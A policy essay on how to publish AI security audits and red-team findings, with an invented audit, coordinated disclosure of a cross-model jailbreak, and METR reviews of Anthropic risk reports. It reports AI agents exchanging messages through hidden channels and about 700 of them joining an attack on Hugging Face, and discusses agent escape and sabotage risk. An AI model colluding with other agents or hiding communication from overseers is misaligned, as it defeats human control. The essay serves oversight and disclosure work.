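Audits depend on what employees are willing to admit. An engineer may tell an auditor that her team ignored an alarm for two weeks, but not if she expects it to be published. Leaving out her name may not hide her identity, because a team that guards model weights might have only five members.

The public version can leave out interviews and state only what the auditor concluded from them. The PCAOB similarly keeps its inspections confidential and makes the results public. Keeping the report inside the company doesn't solve the problem, because the engineer probably worries more about her manager than about a stranger, and executives still read the full report under board-only disclosure. Protection from retaliation would help her more than secrecy would.

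Companies also fear lawsuits. If an auditor reports that a developer's weights are poorly protected and thieves later copy them, investors could use the report to argue that the company knew about the weakness and did nothing. Its lawyers might therefore advise it to commission a narrower audit, or none. This would be a serious loss, particularly where audits are voluntary.

Keeping an audit report secret gives a company only partial protection, however. In an American lawsuit, the other side can usually demand relevant documents unless legal privilege protects them, so a damaging report may come out anyway. A company that can show it fixed the problem is in a better position than one with no audit. Legislators could strengthen this incentive to audit and fix problems by limiting the use of a finding in court if the company fixed the problem by a set deadline. A company that ignored the finding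 would get no protection, since the people it harmed have a fair complaint.

### What a company should promise, and when

The evidence best supports publishing a summary that the auditor has approved and making the full report available to an authority. Bystanders would learn something, whereas they learn nothing when reports go only to customers in confidence. The authority, which has no financial interest in the company, could check what the summary left out. Publishing the full report would add little for most readers, and some of the extra detail would help thieves. Keeping the results within the board is defensible for an exploratory audit, but not for one that the company mentions in its advertising.

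This answer depends on having an authority that can read the details, understand them and keep them safe. In the EU, the AI Office can do this. The United States doesn't yet have an obvious candidate, because CAISI has stopped publishing its assessments of models and has no permanent legal standing. Until that changes, the main protection American readers could have is the auditor's statement that the summary is fair, and its reliability will depend on the auditor.

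A company that decides whether to publish an audit report after reading it will tend to publish good news, so readers will see a better record than the industry deserves. The signatories of the White House Accord are due to hire their auditors by December 31, 2026. They could write the publication terms into those contracts before anyone knows the findings, including the date of the summary and the auditor's right to object to the summary.

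## Preparing the public version of an audit or red-team report

A contract can set the date of the public summary and give the auditor the right to object to it, but someone still has to decide what the summary contains. If a company makes one decision about the whole report, it may withhold 200 harmless pages because one page is dangerous. It can publish more, at less risk, by going through the findings one at a time with the auditor.

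### Questions to ask about each finding

Someone who didn't make the repair should retest the model before the auditor reports whether the company has fixed a vulnerability. Because repairs to a model are rarely complete, the auditor should also report how much less often the attack works after the repair.

Whether to publish the details of a finding depends partly on whether attackers could use them and whether they probably know them already. The auditor can estimate how much work an attacker would save by reading the finding. The name of a server with a weak password might save weeks, while the fact that managers skipped a review saves almost nothing. If a jailbreak has been on a public forum for a month, attackers probably know about it, so leaving it out of the report mainly keeps it from customers.

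If an attack described in the report also works on other companies' models, fixing the company's own model doesn't make the attack safe to publish, and the other developers need to know about it before the public does.

Outsiders may need some information about a flaw to protect themselves. A hospital may be able to turn off the affected feature, and a website owner may need to save the logs of an AI agent's visit. They usually need only an instruction and a few dates, which the company can give them without describing the attack.

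The answers determine who should see the details first. The narrowest audience is the people fixing the flaw and the executives and directors responsible for the fix. The next audience is an authority, followed by customers or other developers who have to act, and then the public. Unless the company publishes a finding immediately, it should set a date for sharing it with a wider audience, because otherwise nobody has a reason to reconsider the secrecy once the flaw is fixed. If the fix is late, the auditor can agree in writing to one extension. After that, the public should learn that the company missed its deadline, but not how to exploit the flaw.

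A warning that helps customers protect themselves can also help attackers. Suppose a flaw lets strangers read customers' stored files, the repair will take a month, and customers could protect themselves by deleting the files. A warning sent to thousands of customers will soon reach attackers. The company should still send it, because the customers are the ones harmed if strangers read their files, but it can tell them to delete the files now and explain why after the repair.

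### Six findings from an invented audit

In this example, an auditor examines whether a criminal gang, helped by one employee, could copy the weights of a company's best released model. She also examines the company's controls on its AI agents, and her team spends two weeks attacking the model's safeguards. She finishes her fieldwork on October 30, 2026 and delivers her report on November 9. The contract sets December 9 as the date for the public summary.

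| Finding | Answers to the questions | Who gets the details first | What happens later |
|---|---|---|---|
| A backup account can copy the weights without a second person's approval | Open until February 26; very useful to a thief, who probably doesn't know it; affects only this company; outsiders can't do anything about it | Repair team, executives, board and authority | The public learns the area and the repair after a retest, or the area alone on March 31 if the repair is late |
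| A test environment for agents had an open internet connection for 19 days | Fixed; no longer useful to attackers; other developers may have made the same mistake | The public, in the December summary | Nothing more to release |
| 3 of 40 privileged accounts had no hardware key, a physical device needed to log in | Fixed on November 2; useful to a thief only before then; outsiders don't need to act | Repair team | The public gets the numbers in December, after the auditor checks all 40 accounts |
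| An attack prompt gets dangerous chemical advice from four companies' models | Partly fixed here, and perhaps open elsewhere; very useful to attackers, some of whom may know it | The affected developers and the authority | The public learns in December that it exists, and on January 14 who has responded; the wording stays secret |
| The company has never tested its procedure for shutting down agents | Open; little use to attackers; outsiders could suffer if an agent escapes | The public, in the December summary | The company publishes the result of a drill by January 29 |
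| The audit left out models that the company runs only internally | No use to attackers; readers need it to understand the opinion | The public, in the December summary | The company says whether the next audit will include them |

The backup account is the hardest case. Publishing even the general area of the problem could attract a thief, but a clean opinion would be false. The auditor can say in December that there is an open problem and name the area later. Until the repair is complete, the company reduces the risk by having security staff approve every backup by hand.

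The company also hasn't yet rehearsed its shutdown procedure, but it has no good reason to hide this. Knowing about it doesn't help a thief get in, and people who might have to deal with a runaway agent benefit if the company rehearses soon.

The public summary might read as follows:

> **Independent security audit: public summary, December 9, 2026.** From September 7 to October 30, 2026, we examined, at assurance level AAL-2, how the company protects the weights of its most capable released model from a criminal gang helped by one employee. We covered the training cluster, customer servers, backups and the accounts that AI agents use. We also tested the company's controls on agents, and attacked the model's safeguards for two weeks. At the company's request, we did not examine models that it runs only internally, and this opinion does not apply to them. In our opinion, the company met the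 agreed standard in the areas we examined, with two exceptions. The first is an open problem, which a temporary control makes harder to exploit. We will name the area after we have retested the repair, or on March 31, 2027 if the repair is late. The second is that the company has never tested its procedure for shutting down agents. It will do so and publish the result by January 29. We also found that a test environment for agents was open to the internet from August 5 to August 24. The company closed the connection, and we checked the logs and found no sign that an agent had used it. Three of 40 privileged accounts had no hardware key. The company corrected this on November 2, and we checked all 40. An attack prompt obtained dangerous advice from this model and from three other developers' models. We alerted the developers on October 16 and will report on their responses on January 14, but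 we will not publish the prompt. The company removed technical details from two findings and left out no finding. We have read this summary and consider it fair. The company has given the full report to the EU's AI Office. This opinion lapses on October 30, 2027, or earlier if the company moves the weights to a new site.

The summary doesn't give a separate result for each place where the company stores the weights. If the auditor had praised the training cluster and the customer servers but said nothing about the backups, a thief could have guessed that the flaw was in the backups. Someone on the audit team should therefore read the finished text as a thief would, looking for harmless facts that could be combined to reveal something sensitive.

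Once the company has fixed the accounts that lacked hardware keys, it has little reason to withhold how many there were, though it might prefer to write "a small number." Three accounts out of 40 would suggest an oversight, while 30 out of 40 would suggest that the company had ignored its own policy, and readers can't tell which happened without the numbers.

The scope, the exclusions and the auditor's overall opinion can nearly always be public because they don't tell anyone how to break in. A thief already knows the company has weights and backups. Without the exclusions, readers would assume the opinion covered the internal models, which may be more capable than the released one and have fewer safeguards. If the company hasn't announced a model, though, the auditor can write that she left out one system she can't describe. If the opinion is adverse and nobody can quickly reduce the danger,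 a short delay with a fixed end date is reasonable, provided the company doesn't advertise the audit in the meantime.

### Coordinated disclosure when the flaw is in a model

The attack prompt needs its own procedure because no single company can fix every affected model. Software researchers use coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the maker about a flaw privately and publish after a fix or an agreed delay. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives makers 90 days. The deadline pressures makers that would otherwise ignore the report.

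For a flaw in a model, it is sensible to publish something after 90 days, but the finder needn't publish the attack itself. In the example, the auditor can report on January 14, 90 days after she told the developers, which of them responded and how much less often the prompt now works. If she published the prompt's wording as soon as one developer had added a filter, people could use it against the other three models, and against any copy of a model that runs outside its developer's control. If the prompt produced only rude jokes, she could publish the wording after 90 days even if some developers had done nothing.

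*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a flaw-disclosure system for general-purpose AI, adapted from the one used for software. Researchers would submit flaw reports in a standard form and follow agreed rules of conduct. Developers would run disclosure programmes that accept a broad range of flaws, including ones that aren't conventional security bugs. Shared infrastructure would pass each report to everyone who may need to act on it.

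Such infrastructure would have saved the auditor from having to find the right person at each developer, and made her less likely to overlook a small company whose model has the same weakness. But a central office that held working attacks on many models would be a target for thieves. It could reduce the risk by first sending developers a description of the flaw and releasing the exact prompt only to those who confirm they need it for testing.

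The auditor's contract also lets her attack only her client's model, and other companies' terms of use may forbid her from testing theirs. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre and colleagues (2024) argue that such terms discourage independent research, because researchers risk losing their accounts or being sued. They ask developers to promise a legal safe harbour, which would protect good-faith researchers from lawsuits if they follow the company's disclosure rules, and a technical safe harbour, which would protect them from having their accounts suspended for doing the research.

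The technical promise matters because a company can stop a project without going to court by closing the researcher's account. But an automated system can't easily tell a researcher asking about nerve agents from a poisoner, and a poisoner could claim to be doing research. Longpre and colleagues suggest that independent bodies could vet researchers, or that companies could offer a fair appeal to people whose accounts they suspend. Vetting people before they start is safer for research on chemical weapons, while an appeal may be enough for tests of bias.

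Brundage and colleagues want safe harbours for auditors too, if they follow established best practices. They also want to avoid a liability gap, where someone is harmed and nobody is responsible. A developer's promise wouldn't settle who is responsible, because it binds only the developer, and a third party whose data the researcher exposed could still sue.

In the example, the auditor avoids the problem by asking five other developers to try the prompt on their own models. Three report that it works. This takes longer than testing the models herself, and a developer could give a false answer, but she doesn't have to break anyone's terms.

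### What published reviews have withheld

The best public examples of selective disclosure are METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assesses whether the company's models might act on their own in ways that lead to a catastrophe. It came out in October 2025 alongside an internal review and METR's review.

Anthropic marked each redaction where it occurred in the text. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), written with access to the original, confirmed that the marks were accurate, so readers could be assured that Anthropic hadn't cut other passages without saying so. METR also asked Anthropic to summarise some of the redacted details about the differences between models. Readers of the final version learned that METR had received an estimate of the increase in training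 compute, but not the figure itself. METR agreed with withholding it and identified these details as the only redactions that mattered to its assessment, so readers knew where they had to trust METR.

METR also published a list of assumptions it had asked Anthropic to confirm, but couldn't publish the answers. It did disclose that one answer had changed, which shows readers that its questions had an effect. Anthropic had first described the training pressure on the models' written reasoning as negligible, but when METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. METR also disclosed that it had been able to interview only one employee to check the answers.

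METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6, counts five redactions and judges them by their scope, the reasons given, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether the hidden text affected any of METR's disagreements with the report. Anthropic had labelled four redactions as protecting intellectual property. METR found that one of these contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive. METR also thought Anthropic could publish part of one passage with little harm. Readers can't check these judgements, but they learn much more from them than from a redaction marked only "confidential".

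In March, METR (2026) published reviews of both the February and the March versions of Anthropic's report. An appendix lists each criticism that METR dropped after Anthropic's revisions, including two it had considered significant. Readers can therefore see whether METR dropped a criticism because Anthropic answered it or because the reviewers became milder. In May, METR also released the original and updated versions of another review (METR, 2026).

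METR marked several issues as resolved by private correspondence, so readers know that the reviewers were satisfied but not always what answer they received. Anthropic could have vetoed the March review. However, Anthropic had let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders could have noticed if none appeared. METR wants future agreements to let companies redact a review but not block it.

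In the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a company could withdraw silently at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information. Companies could also remove or anonymise such information, and METR noted this only if it considered the change highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. These terms may have persuaded cautious companies to take part, but readers can't tell whether a company with worse results left. METR acknowledged that it hadn't designed the pilot to provide robust accountability. An evaluator could keep most of the appeal to cautious companies by letting participants leave during a trial period, then publishing the names of those that stay.

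### System cards and incident reports

A system card, which describes a model's tests and safeguards and is published when the model is released, can contain a fact that changes the meaning of a sentence in another report. Anthropic's risk report on Opus 4.6 relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees thought the model could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic disclosed in the system card that three of them had originally thought this likely and two had thought it already possible, and that all five changed their answers after the company followed up. Someone who read only the risk report would have thought the staff had agreed from the start. METR pointed out the difference between the two documents and thought the follow-up might have put pressure on the five employees.

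When an outside group tests a model, the company can choose which of the group's results to put in the model card. Readers can rely less on the company's description if the testers also publish. METR, for example, released its own test summaries for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and for Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

A company can also disclose a serious failure without many people noticing. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had been off for a large set of contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes this as the most serious matter in the report, but most press coverage led with a change in Anthropic's estimate of the risk from misaligned models. Anthropic was right to publish the failure, since it had ended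 and other developers could check for the same mistake. But a failure that lasted eleven months belongs in a report's opening summary, where busy readers will see it.

The attack on Hugging Face required a different approach, because the victim had disclosed the break-in before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. On August 26, OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, published reports on it. METR reported that about 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Other developers can see from these numbers that they need to look for hidden channels between agents, and the numbers are safe to publish because they don't include instructions for building one. METR also gave its view of the agents' motive. That view depends much more on how the investigators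 interpreted the messages, so outside researchers would need a sample of the messages to check it.

The reports appeared about six weeks after Hugging Face's announcement. That is a reasonable time for a detailed explanation, though far too long for a first warning to a victim. Having outsiders report separately was also a good choice, since OpenAI had an obvious interest in how people understood the attack. In July, METR had published a list of the questions such an investigation should answer and the access it might need. Publishing the questions beforehand lets readers see which ones the investigators failed to answer.

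### When an accurate summary misleads

A company can mislead readers without publishing a false sentence. In its August 2026 public report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

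The public wording matched Anthropic's central estimate, so it wasn't false, but it made an uncertain estimate sound like a limit the company hadn't reached. A fair version would have been "about two, and possibly more, though our estimate is more likely too high than too low". METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR published this conclusion on November 5, so readers could have relied on the wording in Anthropic's August report for 83 days.

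On the same day, METR published its own study of the speed of Anthropic's research, based on eleven weeks of access to internal data and staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative. The researchers could share their main conclusions freely, and they included a table of the important evidence they could and couldn't discuss.

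Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive and might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. This concern is legitimate, and the questions about attackers don't cover it, because here the people who could misuse the information are competitors. Withholding the details also suited a company that was about to sell shares to the public, and outsiders can't tell how much each reason contributed.

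These redactions are a greater loss to readers than the five in the Opus 4.6 report. METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Experts would almost certainly agree about a hidden log that plainly showed an account was closed, but they might reach different conclusions from ambiguous evidence, so readers lose a useful check if only one group can see it.

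### Checking the redactions

On the day the company publishes the summary, the auditor should confirm that it is fair. To do this, the auditor needs the final text, a few days to read it and a contractual right to publish an objection if the company won't change it. If METR had been able to do this in August, readers could have seen its objection alongside Anthropic's wording. The auditor's statement should cover emphasis as well as accuracy, because an accurate summary can still put the worst finding where few people will look.

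The company should also count its omissions and explain them, and the auditor should say whether they affect her conclusions. A count alone isn't enough, because one missing paragraph might contain the only serious finding. A useful note might read: "The company removed four passages. Two describe open flaws and two identify employees. Our conclusions don't depend on any of them. We think the company could have published one of them." If the conclusions do depend on omitted evidence, the auditor should say so, as METR did in November. She should also count any findings that the company left out completely, because readers can't otherwise tell that they are missing.

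To settle a disagreement over whether a redaction was necessary, an authority needs the full text, not just the note. That includes the reasons for each redaction, which are usually confidential too. The law limits the grounds for redaction in some places, but those limits have little effect if no official can compare the two versions. But every extra copy of the full text, including the evaluator's, adds to the risk of theft. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

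Where no suitable authority exists, the company could let a second evaluator read the hidden evidence under the same confidentiality terms. The company shouldn't choose this evaluator alone, and both evaluators should be free to publish whether they agree. The speed of Anthropic's research, for example, is uncertain, so if a second group reached 1.4 from the same evidence, the public would learn something important even without seeing the data.
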